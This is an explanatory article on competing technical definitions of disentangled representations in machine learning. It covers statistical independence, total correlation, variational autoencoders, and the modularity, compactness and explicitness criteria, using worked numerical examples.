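# Competing definitions of a disentangled representation

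## What was a disentangled representation supposed to be?

In machine learning, a disentangled representation encodes data so that separate causes of variation occupy separate parts of the code. Photographs of faces, for example, can differ in identity, expression and lighting, each of which affects many of the same pixels. A disentangled code would hold identity in one part and expression in another. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) trace the idea back at least to a 1992 paper by Schmidhuber, and the word "disentangling" to a 2009 monograph by Yoshua Bengio. They also found no generally agreed definition. Researchers have since proposed several exact ones, and a code can satisfy one but fail another.

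Nearly all of the definitions assume the same setting. A few underlying quantities, the factors of variation y1, y2 and so on, take certain values. Some process g, such as a camera or a graphics program, turns these values into an observation x, usually an image. An encoder e, usually a trained neural network, then turns x into a code z, which is a list of numbers z1, z2 and so on. Each position in that list is a latent dimension. So x = g(y) and z = e(x), and the composition z = e(g(y)) is a map from factors to code. The encoder receives only x and never the factors themselves. The question is how z should relate to y. (Letters vary between papers, and some authors write z for the factors.)

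Higgins and colleagues give the example of a grid with one object, which can move left, right, up and down and can change colour in steps around a circle of hues. If the object moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. Suppose the grid has eight columns and eight rows, and there are eight hues. Then y1 is the column, y2 the row and y3 the colour, each a number from 0 to 7, and the world has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 states. An image of one state may consist of thousands of pixel values. A step to the right changes the pixels where the object was and where it now is, and a change of colour alters some of those same pixels, so no pixel represents colour alone or position alone. The code (y1, y2, y3) would be an ideal result, at least as long as all 512 states are equally likely, and the disagreements are about codes that differ from it.

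### Separation and invariance

Much of the later work starts from an aim set out by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) in *Representation Learning*, a survey that later papers usually cite by its 2013 journal date. They were concerned that the factors behind the data interact. For example, light sources, shapes and materials jointly produce an image, and overlapping shadows can look like the edge of an object that isn't there. They wanted networks to learn from large amounts of unlabelled data how to separate such factors. They recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information about the data as is practical. If some compression is desirable, they would first drop the directions of variation that are rarest in the training data.

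The instruction to discard little distinguishes this aim from invariance, an older goal in pattern recognition. A feature is invariant to a factor if it stays the same when the factor changes. If the only task in the grid world is to name the object's colour, then position is a nuisance, or variation irrelevant to the task, and an encoder that outputs only y3 is perfect. But that encoder's output is useless for a later task such as telling whether the object is in the top row. Bengio and colleagues argued that one often cannot tell beforehand which variation will matter, and that a single set of features may have to serve several tasks. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012) gave the example of recognising facial expressions, where identity is irrelevant but may account for most of the difference between the images. A code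 that keeps identity and expression separate would work equally well for recognising faces and recognising expressions.

The survey does not fully separate the two goals. In a later section, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they would like features that are invariant to what is irrelevant and disentangle what is relevant, and repeated that it is often hard to know in advance which is which. Later authors disagreed about whether disentangling includes invariance. Higgins and colleagues note that one line of research uses "disentangling" to mean removing nuisances, and they reject that usage for their own work. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) includes a form of invariance in its definition. In its example of fruit images, type, colour and size are factors, while background colour and shadows are nuisances. The part of the code that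 describes a factor must carry no further information about the nuisances once the value of that factor is known.

The requirement to keep information is the easier half of the original aim to define exactly, but it is far too weak alone, because the raw image meets it without separating anything. Bengio and colleagues left open how to turn "separate" into an objective for training a network.

### Measuring information

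The usual measure of how uncertain a variable is, and so of how much one learns from its value, is entropy, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads is usually right. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears, on average, when one learns another:

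I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Suppose a friend tosses the fair coin out of sight and reports the result. If the report is always true, it has 1 bit of mutual information with the toss. If the friend reports a different coin's result instead, the mutual information is 0 bits. If the friend misreports one toss in ten at random, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

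When all states of the grid world are equally likely, each factor has 3 bits of entropy and the whole state has 9. The invariant encoder that outputs only colour keeps 3 of those 9 bits and loses 6.

A definition based on mutual information with single factors can disagree with one based on how the code changes when a factor changes, even if the code has only one dimension. Suppose the factors are two fair coins and the code is a lamp that lights up whenever they show the same face. Turning over either coin switches the lamp, but the lamp has zero mutual information with each coin alone and 1 bit with the pair.

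### Two readings of one sentence

Informally, people say that in a disentangled code one dimension goes with one factor. More explicit definitions require either one factor per dimension or one dimension per factor. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use the first and require that a change in one dimension of the code correspond to a change in exactly one factor, though they call this definition "clearly a simplistic one". Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, use the second and say that a change in a single factor should lead to a change in a single element of the code.

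These requirements differ, as we can see from two codes. In both examples, the object stays in one row, so only its column y1 and colour y3 vary.

The circle code, z = (y1, cos(2πy3/8), sin(2πy3/8)), places the eight hues on a circle, which is sensible because hue 7 is next to hue 0. Every dimension depends on only one factor, so the code has one factor per dimension. But it does not have one dimension per factor, because each single step in colour changes two dimensions.

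The packed code is z = (8·y1 + y3, 0), where y1 is the column and y3 is the colour. Changing either factor changes only the first dimension, so each factor affects only one dimension. But that dimension mixes column and colour. When its value goes from 7 to 8, the column changes from 0 to 1 and the colour changes from 7 to 0. Both factors can still be recovered from the value.

Few people would want to call the packed code disentangled. People who ask for one dimension per factor presumably assume that different factors get different dimensions. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) states this assumption as a strong notion of disentanglement, in which each factor has its own neuron to represent it. Any code that meets this notion also has one factor per dimension. The paper contrasts this notion with the original definition, which it attributes to Bengio's 2009 monograph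 and which requires only that each neuron represent a single factor. The circle code meets only the weaker, original definition.

The ambiguity is harmless in one special case, which may be the one many people have in mind. Suppose the code is linear, z = My, with as many dimensions as factors and no loss of information. One factor per dimension then means that each row of the matrix M has a single non-zero entry, and one dimension per factor means the same for each column. Because M is square and invertible, either condition implies the other. The two readings can differ once the code is nonlinear or has spare dimensions, and trained networks are usually nonlinear and often have spare dimensions. For example, Locatello and colleagues gave all their networks ten latent dimensions, including those trained on Shapes3D, a set of artificial images with six factors.

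The choice also affects how researchers score codes. A common score, the mutual information gap, takes the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about a factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger and divides by the factor's entropy. In the circle code, the cosine and the sine each carry 2.25 of the 3 bits about colour, so the gap for colour is 0. In the packed code, the first dimension carries all 3 bits about each factor and the other carries none, so both factors get a perfect gap of 1. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) points out that the gap does not penalise a dimension for mixing factors, and adds a second score that does. Only a one-to-one match between dimensions and factors is perfect on both scores. According to *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), existing scores do not always correlate because they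 are designed to reflect different characteristics of disentanglement.

Almudévar and Ortega attribute the requirement of one factor per dimension to the survey by Bengio and colleagues. They list Kim and Mnih, Higgins and co-authors (2017), and Suter and co-authors (2019) among those who adopted it. They place Locatello and colleagues and Kumar and co-authors (2018) under a different requirement, one dimension per factor. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that other papers require both. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also credits Bengio and colleagues with one factor per dimension, and adds that the factors should be independent.

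This attribution goes somewhat beyond what Bengio and colleagues wrote. Their survey's two sections on disentangling contain no rule about single dimensions, and elsewhere in the survey they expect some factors, such as an object's position in space, to need a group of numbers. A year later, in *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) described a disentangling code as one from which a simple transformation, for example a linear one, can predict the factors, ideally using only a few elements of the code. This description allows the circle code's pair of numbers for colour.

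### The network behind most of the examples

Much of this literature grew up around one type of network, the variational autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses x into z and a decoder that tries to rebuild x from z. In the variational kind, the encoder typically outputs a mean and a variance for each latent dimension, and during training the decoder works from a random draw from that distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give the quantity that training maximises, averaged over the data:

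E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. After training, researchers normally take the means of q as the code. The β-VAE, a popular variant, multiplies the penalty by a factor β greater than 1. Wang and colleagues report that larger values of β encourage more disentangled codes but harm reconstruction, so in practice this method trades one half of Bengio, Courville and Vincent's aim against the other.

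The decoder also lets researchers test a representation by eye. In a latent traversal, they vary one dimension, hold the rest fixed and look at the resulting images. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) bases its definition on this procedure. Varying one dimension should change one aspect of the image, such as the direction a face points, and leave the person's identity and expression unchanged. This test suits codes that use one number per factor. But in the circle code, varying the cosine while holding the sine fixed produces mostly pairs that lie off the circle. The encoder never outputs these pairs, and training doesn't determine what the decoder should draw for them.

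### Four families of definition

Attempts to replace the informal sentence with an exact condition fall into four families. The first equates disentanglement with statistical independence between the latent dimensions, often measured by their total correlation, which is zero exactly when they are independent. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) is a recent example. The second, which two teams proposed independently in 2018, sets three separate criteria: modularity (one factor per dimension), compactness (one dimension per factor) and explicitness (every factor is recoverable from the code). The third, from Higgins and colleagues, starts with the symmetries of the world, such as shifts to the left and right, and requires each type of transformation to affect only its own part of the code. The fourth is causal and defines disentanglement by what happens to the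 code when someone sets a factor directly, overriding whatever normally determines its value. Suter and co-authors' 2019 paper is an early example.

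## Is it enough that the latent dimensions are statistically independent?

Statistical independence is the oldest of the four kinds of definition and the easiest to test. By this definition, a code is disentangled if knowing some of its dimensions gives no information about the others. Because this condition refers only to the code, a researcher can test it on a large sample of codes without knowing any of the factors. This made independence an attractive substitute for a goal defined in terms of unknown factors.

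If the factors vary independently and each has its own latent dimension, then the latent dimensions are also independent. Training a network for independence relies on the converse, that independent dimensions will each encode one factor. The converse is false in general, but it holds in one important special case.

### From sensory messages to factorial codes

The neurophysiologist Horace Barlow (1961) proposed redundancy reduction as a principle of how sensory pathways are organised. A message is redundant if one can predict part of it from the rest, as one can often predict a pixel's brightness from its neighbours. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow stressed that removing redundancy need not lose information, because one can reconstruct the input from a true redundancy-reducing code.

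Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) explained in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* how independent code elements would help an animal learn which events predict a reward. To learn this, the animal must know how often each event happens overall. If feature A occurs 10% of the time, feature B occurs 20% of the time, and the two are independent, then A occurs without B 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time, and the animal doesn't have to count that combination separately. With twenty independent yes-or-no features, twenty probabilities give the frequency of every combination. Without independence, the animal might need a separate probability for each of more than a million combinations.

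Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, turned this aim into a way to train neural networks. In a factorial code, a term he took from Barlow and colleagues, the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code elements. He set three conditions for a binary factorial code: every element is 0 or 1, one can reconstruct the input from the code, and each element is independent of all the others together. In one of his examples, the inputs are retinal images of several objects with independent positions. Pixels of the same object are correlated, so a factorial code would not give them separate elements, but it could have different elements for the positions of different objects.

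For each code element, his method trains a predictor network to guess the element's value from all the others, while the encoder network learns to make these guesses as bad as possible. A binary element is independent of the others if the best guess is always its average value. The predictors have to be nonlinear. In the earlier example of the two coins and the lamp, a linear predictor cannot guess from the coins whether the lamp is on, but a nonlinear one can predict it perfectly.

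A factorial code can still mix factors, as the same coins show. Suppose the code consists of the first coin and the lamp. The two elements are binary and independent, and together they determine the second coin, since it matches the first exactly when the lamp is on. The code therefore meets all three of Schmidhuber's conditions, but the lamp represents neither coin.

### Total correlation

The usual measure of how far a code is from independence is total correlation, which Watanabe introduced in 1960:

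TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z1) q(z2) … q(zd)) = H(z1) + … + H(zd) − H(z)

Here q(z) is the distribution of the code over the whole data set, and d is the number of latent dimensions. The right-hand side is the sum of the entropies of the separate dimensions minus the entropy of the whole code. If a code contains both coins and the lamp, each of the three dimensions has 1 bit of entropy but the whole code has only 2 bits, so its total correlation is 1 bit, even though any two of the dimensions are independent.

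For Gaussian variables, total correlation depends only on the covariance matrix Σ. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the formula

TC = ½ (ln |diag Σ| − ln |Σ|)

where diag Σ keeps only the variances and the bars denote a determinant. Take two Gaussians with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The determinant of diag Σ is 1, and the determinant of Σ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The total correlation is therefore −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so this is about 0.74 bits.

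The previous section's two codes for column and colour show that a code that mixes the factors can have a lower total correlation than one that keeps them apart. The circle code uses one number for the column and two for the colour. Its dimensions have 3, 2.25 and 2.25 bits of entropy, and the whole code has 6, so its total correlation is 1.5 bits. The packed code puts column and colour into a single number and leaves the other dimension at 0. A constant is independent of everything, so the packed code has a total correlation of 0. Schmidhuber had already noted that a single real-valued element can in theory hold the entire input, and that independence would then force all the other elements to be constant.

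### Penalising dependence in an autoencoder

The β-VAE penalises dependence only indirectly, through the divergence between q(z | x) and the prior p(z). Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the average of this divergence over the data splits into three parts:

E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zj) ‖ p(zj))

To derive this, one writes the ratio q(z | x) / p(z) as a product of three ratios:

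[q(z | x) / q(z)] × [q(z) / ∏ q(zj)] × [∏ q(zj) / p(z)]

The average logarithm of the left-hand ratio is the mutual information between the input and the code, and that of the middle ratio is the total correlation. The average logarithm of the right-hand ratio measures how far each dimension's distribution is from its prior. It splits into a sum over dimensions because the prior's dimensions are independent.

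Suppose that the sampled codes form a two-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that the encoder's noise has variance 0.1 in each dimension. The mutual information is then ½ ln(0.36/0.01) = 1.79 nats, the total correlation is 0.51 nats, and the dimension-wise KL divergence is 0 because each dimension matches its prior. The whole penalty is 2.30 nats. A β-VAE with β = 4 multiplies all of it by 4, including the 1.79 nats that measure how much information the code retains about the image.

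Chen and colleagues proposed the β-TCVAE, which multiplies only the total correlation by β. With β = 4, the penalty in the example is 1.79 + 4 × 0.51 = 3.84 nats instead of 9.21. Kim and Mnih independently proposed an equivalent objective in *Disentangling by Factorising*. Their FactorVAE adds a multiple of the total correlation to the ordinary penalty.

Total correlation is hard to calculate during training because q(z) depends on every image in the data set. Chen and colleagues estimate it from small batches of images. Kim and Mnih shuffle the values of each latent dimension separately across a batch, which removes any dependence between the dimensions, and train a classifier to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimated total correlation is 0.

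Chen and colleagues tested the link between total correlation and disentanglement on two sets of artificial images, one of simple shapes and one of faces. They trained 40 networks for each setting of β and scored the codes with the mutual information gap, which they introduced in the same paper. Among β-TCVAE networks, settings with lower average total correlation had clearly higher average scores. The relation was weaker for the β-VAE, which also scored lower than the β-TCVAE at the same total correlation. Total correlation alone therefore does not determine the score, even on data with independent factors. Scores also varied widely between runs. About half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively well, but the others could still do poorly.

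### Independent dimensions that mix both factors

Suppose the factors y1 and y2 are independent standard Gaussians, for example an object's brightness and its size on suitable scales. Consider the code

z1 = (y1 + y2)/√2, z2 = (y1 − y2)/√2

A high z1 means the object is bright and large, and a high z2 means it is bright and small. Raising brightness by 1 raises both dimensions by 0.71, while raising size by 1 raises z1 by 0.71 and lowers z2 by 0.71.

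To see that z1 and z2 are independent, start with the joint density of the factors:

p(y1, y2) = (1/2π) exp(−(y1² + y2²)/2)

Now add the squares of the two latent dimensions:

z1² + z2² = (y1² + 2y1y2 + y2²)/2 + (y1² − 2y1y2 + y2²)/2 = y1² + y2²

The map from factors to code is a rotation by 45° combined with a reflection, so it does not stretch or compress areas. The density of the code at a point is therefore the density of the factors at the corresponding point:

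p(z1, z2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2) = [exp(−z1²/2)/√(2π)] × [exp(−z2²/2)/√(2π)]

This is a product of two standard Gaussian densities, one for each dimension, so z1 and z2 are independent and their total correlation is exactly 0. The factors can also be recovered exactly, since y1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and y2 = (z1 − z2)/√2. But each dimension has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each factor and shares exactly half a bit of mutual information with it, so the mutual information gap is 0 for both factors.

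Rotations by other angles also leave the dimensions independent, but only multiples of 90° keep each factor in its own dimension. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues generalised this to an impossibility theorem for unsupervised learning. They showed that for any independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every dimension without changing the distribution. No method can therefore identify the right code from observations alone without further assumptions about the model and the data.

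### Why independence works for linear mixtures

Independent component analysis recovers independent sources from their mixtures, such as several voices from microphones that each record a different weighted sum of them. If the mixing is linear, one can look for a linear map that makes the outputs independent again. Bell and Sejnowski, in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, connected this method to Barlow's argument that searching for a factorial code of images should produce line and edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Their algorithm learned edge filters from natural scenes.

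Linear independent component analysis works because most sources are not Gaussian. If the two Gaussian factors are replaced with fair coins whose values are +1 and −1, the same code makes z1 equal 0 when the coins differ and z2 equal 0 when they match. Exactly one of them is always 0, so they are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. Each dimension has 1.5 bits of entropy and the whole code has 2, so the total correlation is 1 bit. Rotating the code back by 45° reduces the total correlation to 0 and separates the coins. As Locatello and colleagues recount, Comon proved in 1994 that the method can identify the sources, up to their order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

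This result does not carry over to arbitrary nonlinear maps, because such a map can turn other distributions into Gaussians and back. If the factors y1 and y2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, applying the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ to each gives two independent standard Gaussians. Mixing these as before and applying Φ to each result gives new dimensions that are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but each depends on both factors. For example, if y2 stays at 0.5 and y1 goes from 0.5 to 0.84, both latent dimensions go from 0.5 to 0.76. A neural network flexible enough to decode images can usually approximate such a map.

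### Independence as one choice of structure

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, proposed a broader goal called decomposition, which has two requirements. First, the codes of different images must overlap to a suitable degree, because too little overlap makes the code only a lookup table and too much leaves it with little information about the image. Second, the distribution of all the codes together must match a prior that the researcher has chosen for its structure. A prior with independent dimensions gives disentanglement in the statistical sense. Other priors can specify clusters, a hierarchy or sparse codes, in which most dimensions are close to 0 for any one image.

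In one experiment, "Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" uses a mixture of four Gaussians as the prior for artificial pinwheel-shaped data. The two dimensions of such a prior need not be independent, since knowing one coordinate can help identify a point's cluster. A penalty on total correlation would discourage this structure, even if the clusters are what the researcher wants to find.

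Mathieu and colleagues accept that the choice of prior is subjective and depends on the model's intended use, but they say the same of the choice of independence. By 2001, Barlow had come to a similar view about the brain, writing that he and others had overemphasized compression and that the best code depends on its use. The two human optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, but the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons, so redundancy probably increases between the nerves and the cortex.

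Mathieu and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues' claim that the β-VAE works because its penalty includes total correlation. They proved that with the usual prior, a Gaussian with equal variances, rotating the code does not change the β-VAE's objective if the encoder's noise and the decoder rotate with it. The earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 shows how this fits with the three-part split. The table gives each part in nats before and after a 45° rotation.

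| Code | Mutual information | Total correlation | Distance of dimensions from prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.8 | 1.79 | 0.51 | 0 | 2.30 |
| After rotation | 1.79 | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

The rotation makes the dimensions independent, but their variances become 1.8 and 0.2 instead of 1, which adds exactly as much to the penalty as removing the correlation subtracts. The β-VAE multiplies the sum of these terms by β, so its penalty is the same for both codes. The β-TCVAE with β = 4 gives the rotated code a lower penalty, 2.30 nats against 3.84. But if the codes already follow the standard Gaussian prior, every rotation has zero total correlation and the β-TCVAE penalty is also the same for all of them.

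In experiments on images of simple shapes, Mathieu and colleagues found that increasing β did not improve disentanglement with the usual prior. Priors that gave the dimensions different variances did raise the scores, because rotations then change the objective. They also mention that β can help indirectly, because most encoders add noise independently to each dimension, often with different variances. A rotated code would need noise correlated across dimensions, which such an encoder cannot produce.

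They used a similar argument to limit the scope of the impossibility theorem. If the noise is equal in all dimensions but the prior is much wider in one, that dimension can hold more information, so training will tend to put an important source of variation there. They accept that this source need not be a true factor, and their definition of decomposition does not refer to true factors.

### A definition or a training pressure?

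Independence has had two roles in this literature, and for some authors it is the definition of disentanglement. For Schmidhuber, a code achieves the goal if it is invertible and its components are independent. Mathieu and colleagues say that disentanglement typically means independence among features, although many authors also want the features to match the true factors. If independence is the whole definition, the mixture of brightness and size is perfectly disentangled. This definition is consistent, but it leaves out the aim of separating particular factors.

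Kim and Mnih encouraged independence during training, but they defined disentanglement by how well dimensions match factors. They called low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient", noting that an encoder that ignores the image and outputs random draws from the prior has a total correlation of 0. Low total correlation is necessary only under their assumptions that the factors are independent and that each has a single dimension. The circle code has one factor per dimension but a total correlation of 1.5 bits.

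Chen and colleagues also trained their model to favor independent dimensions. They wrote that many researchers consider a code with independent dimensions a good starting point, but argued that disentanglement can make sense even if the factors are correlated, in which case the correct code has dependent dimensions. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) builds on this approach, starting from the β-TCVAE and splitting total correlation into smaller terms.

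The penalty may also act on something other than the code people use after training. It applies to random draws from the encoder's output distribution, whereas the code consists of the distribution's means. In a study of more than 12,000 networks, Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the random draws but increased that of the means. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlations between the means.

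Noise can produce such a difference. If two means have variance 0.2 and correlation 0.8, their total correlation is 0.51 nats. Adding independent noise with variance 0.8 to each mean gives random draws with a correlation of 0.16 and a total correlation of 0.01 nats. The study estimated total correlation by fitting Gaussians, which can miss nonlinear dependence such as the dependence between the coins and the lamp, but the average mutual information between pairs of dimensions showed largely the same pattern.

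Researchers also need a separate test of whether a training pressure worked. Chen and colleagues used the mutual information gap. Kim and Mnih held one factor fixed, varied the others and checked which latent dimension changed least. Both tests require the true factor values. Chen and colleagues had no such values for photographs of real faces, so they relied on latent traversals.

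## What do modularity, compactness and explicitness each require?

In 2018, two teams independently defined disentanglement by comparing the code with the true factors, so their definitions apply only to data whose factors are known, such as images from a graphics program. Eastwood and Williams, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, split disentanglement into three criteria. Ridgeway and Mozer, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, proposed essentially the same three under other names.

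| Requirement | Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent dimension carries information about at most one factor | Modularity | Disentanglement |
| A single latent dimension carries each factor | Compactness | Completeness |
| A decoder can recover every factor from the code | Explicitness | Informativeness |

Eastwood and Williams use "disentanglement" for modularity alone. Later papers often report their disentanglement score, but a code with a score of 1 may still spread a factor over several dimensions or lose most of the information about it.

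Eastwood and Williams also set a stricter standard than Ridgeway and Mozer. Their ideal code consists of the true factors in any order, each multiplied by a constant, and leaves any extra dimensions unused. Ridgeway and Mozer call a code compact if "only one or a few" dimensions represent each factor, and explicit if a simple map, such as a linear one, recovers the factors.

### Turning the criteria into scores

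Ridgeway and Mozer base modularity on mutual information. The score of a latent dimension zj is

1 − Σ I(yi; zj)² / ((K − 1) · I(y*; zj)²)

where K is the number of factors, y* is the factor about which zj carries the most information, and the sum runs over all the other factors. The score is 1 if zj carries information about y* only, and 0 if it carries the same amount about every factor. The modularity of the code is the average over its dimensions.

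To measure explicitness, they train a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the whole code for each value of each factor, to distinguish that value from all others. They then calculate the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the value above a random example without it, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing. They do not score compactness.

Eastwood and Williams start by training one regressor per factor to predict that factor from the code. They then record the importance Rij of each latent dimension zi for predicting each factor yj. In a linear regressor, this is the size of the weight on zi. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it depends on how often the trees split the data by the value of zi. Two scores follow from this table of importances:

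disentanglement of zi = 1 + Σ Pij log_K Pij, where Pij is Rij divided by the sum of row i

completeness of yj = 1 + Σ Qij log_d Qij, where Qij is Rij divided by the sum of column j

The first sum runs over the K factors and the second over the d latent dimensions. Each score is 1 minus an entropy, with the logarithm's base set so that the maximum entropy is 1. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower values are better.

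Suppose a code has three latent dimensions, there are two factors, and the importances are as follows.

| Latent dimension | Importance for y1 | Importance for y2 | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| z2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| z3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Completeness** | 0.41 | 0.24 | |

For z1, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, so its disentanglement is 0.53. The y1 column adds up to 1.4, so its shares are 0.64, 0.36 and 0. Their entropy in base 3 is 0.59, so y1 has a completeness of 0.41. The shares for y2 are 0.06, 0.31 and 0.63, with an entropy of 0.76 and a completeness of 0.24. The completeness of y2 is lower because z1 and z2 also help to predict it, even though z3 represents only y2.

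To score the whole code, Eastwood and Williams average completeness over the factors, which gives 0.33. They average disentanglement over the dimensions, weighting each dimension by its share of the total importance. Each of the three rows adds up to 1, so the weights are equal and the disentanglement score is 0.51.

If the same numbers were mutual information in bits, Ridgeway and Mozer's formula would give the three dimensions modularity scores of 0.99, 0 and 1, an average of 0.66. The two formulas give the same scores to the best and worst dimensions, but differ when a dimension carries a little information about a second factor. The 0.1 that z1 carries about y2 lowers its score by about 1% under Ridgeway and Mozer's formula and by almost half under the other.

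They also treat unused dimensions differently. Adding a fourth dimension with a row of (0.01, 0.01) leaves Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement at 0.51, because the new dimension has hardly any weight. Ridgeway and Mozer's average is unweighted, so it falls from 0.66 to 0.50. Completeness rises from 0.33 to 0.44, even though the first three dimensions are unchanged, because a factor spread over three of four dimensions counts as less spread out than a factor spread over all three of three.

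Neither score matches the written definition in every case. In the earlier code made of the first coin and the lamp, each dimension carries information about at most one coin. Ridgeway and Mozer inferred from their definition that a modular code splits into parts, one for each factor, that do not respond to the other factors. This code cannot be split that way, because turning over either coin switches the lamp.

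Eastwood and Williams's score does detect the mixing but attributes it to the wrong element. A decision tree uses only the first element to predict the first coin, but it uses both elements equally to predict the second. The rows are therefore (1, 0.5) for the first element and (0, 0.5) for the lamp. The lamp gets a disentanglement of 1, while the first element, which is an exact copy of a coin, gets 0.08. A definition based on which factors can change a dimension would avoid both problems.

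All these formulas also work best when the factors are independent. If a fruit's type predicts its colour, a dimension for type must carry information about colour. Later authors have rewritten the criteria for correlated factors.

### How far the criteria are separate

Ridgeway and Mozer drew sixteen two-dimensional codes to show which criteria can hold without the others. Eight are noisy versions of the other eight. The table describes six of the sixteen. In the table, a code counts as explicit only if a linear classifier can recover the factors.

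| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two binary factors, one per dimension | yes | yes | yes |
| The same code with heavy noise | yes | yes | no |
| Two binary factors, mixed across both dimensions | no | no | yes |
| Two binary factors, both on one dimension | no | yes | for one factor only |
| One factor with four values, spread over both dimensions | yes | no | yes |
| One factor with four values, in a row on one dimension | yes | yes | no |

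Any code for a single factor is modular, because there is no other factor to mix in. But these codes differ in how easily one value can be separated from the rest. Suppose the factor has four values. A straight line can separate any one of them from the other three if they lie at the corners of a square, but no single line can separate a middle value from the others if they lie in a row.

None of the sixteen codes is compact and fully explicit without also being modular. Such a code is impossible with a linear decoder when two binary factors occur in all four combinations. If one dimension carries both factors, the decoder can place one threshold on it for each factor, and two thresholds divide a line into three intervals, too few to separate the four combinations. A more powerful decoder makes such a code possible, as the packed code for column and colour shows.

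Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, tested the opposite case, where the code separates the factors but they can barely be recovered from it. They gave each of eight factors its own dimension and replaced a growing share of each value with random noise. They found that modularity and compactness can be high even when explicitness is minimal. When each value is 20% factor and 80% noise, for example, the factor accounts for only about 6% of the variance of its dimension, but no other factor accounts for any. At 100% noise there are no factors left to separate, so Carbonneau and colleagues say that modularity and compactness require some explicitness, but that modularity and compactness scores do not show how much is present.

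Trained networks can also do well on one criterion and poorly on another. When Ridgeway and Mozer raised β in a β-VAE trained on images of video game characters, modularity improved and explicitness got worse.

Carbonneau and colleagues explain that the relation between modularity and compactness depends on the size of the code. If there are as many latent dimensions as factors, the code represents every factor, and each dimension carries at most one, then each factor gets exactly one dimension. A perfectly modular code of this size is therefore also perfectly compact. A perfectly compact code need not be modular, because two factors can share one dimension while another stays unused, as in the packed code. With more dimensions than factors, a modular code can use several dimensions for the same factor. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues add in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) that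 perfect modularity and perfect compactness are incompatible once the dimensions in use outnumber the factors. Their networks had twice as many dimensions as factors, and on Shapes3D their autoencoder scored 0.95 for modularity but 0.55 for compactness.

Large codes can also inflate the modularity score. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built codes that mix the factors linearly and scored them with Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement measure. The score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the codes still mixed the factors.

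The scores for all three criteria leave open whether the axes of the code should matter. The rotated code for brightness and size in the previous section is perfectly explicit but not at all modular. Eastwood and Williams treat this as a limit of their framework. When Gaussian factors make the right rotation impossible to find, they consider only informativeness a valid measure. Carbonneau and colleagues go further and argue that rotating a perfectly disentangled code leaves its factors separate, so a good measure should give the rotated code a perfect score. Accepting this would mean defining modularity for directions or subspaces of the code instead of single dimensions.

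### Does each factor need a single dimension?

Requiring one dimension per factor suits independent component analysis, where the usual task is to recover a known number of sources with the same number of outputs. Eastwood and Williams extended this ideal to codes with spare dimensions. They cite a 1997 error measure by Yang and Amari that already had one term like disentanglement and another like completeness. The mutual information gap also requires a single dimension per factor, and it is 0 whether a factor is encoded equally in two dimensions or in four.

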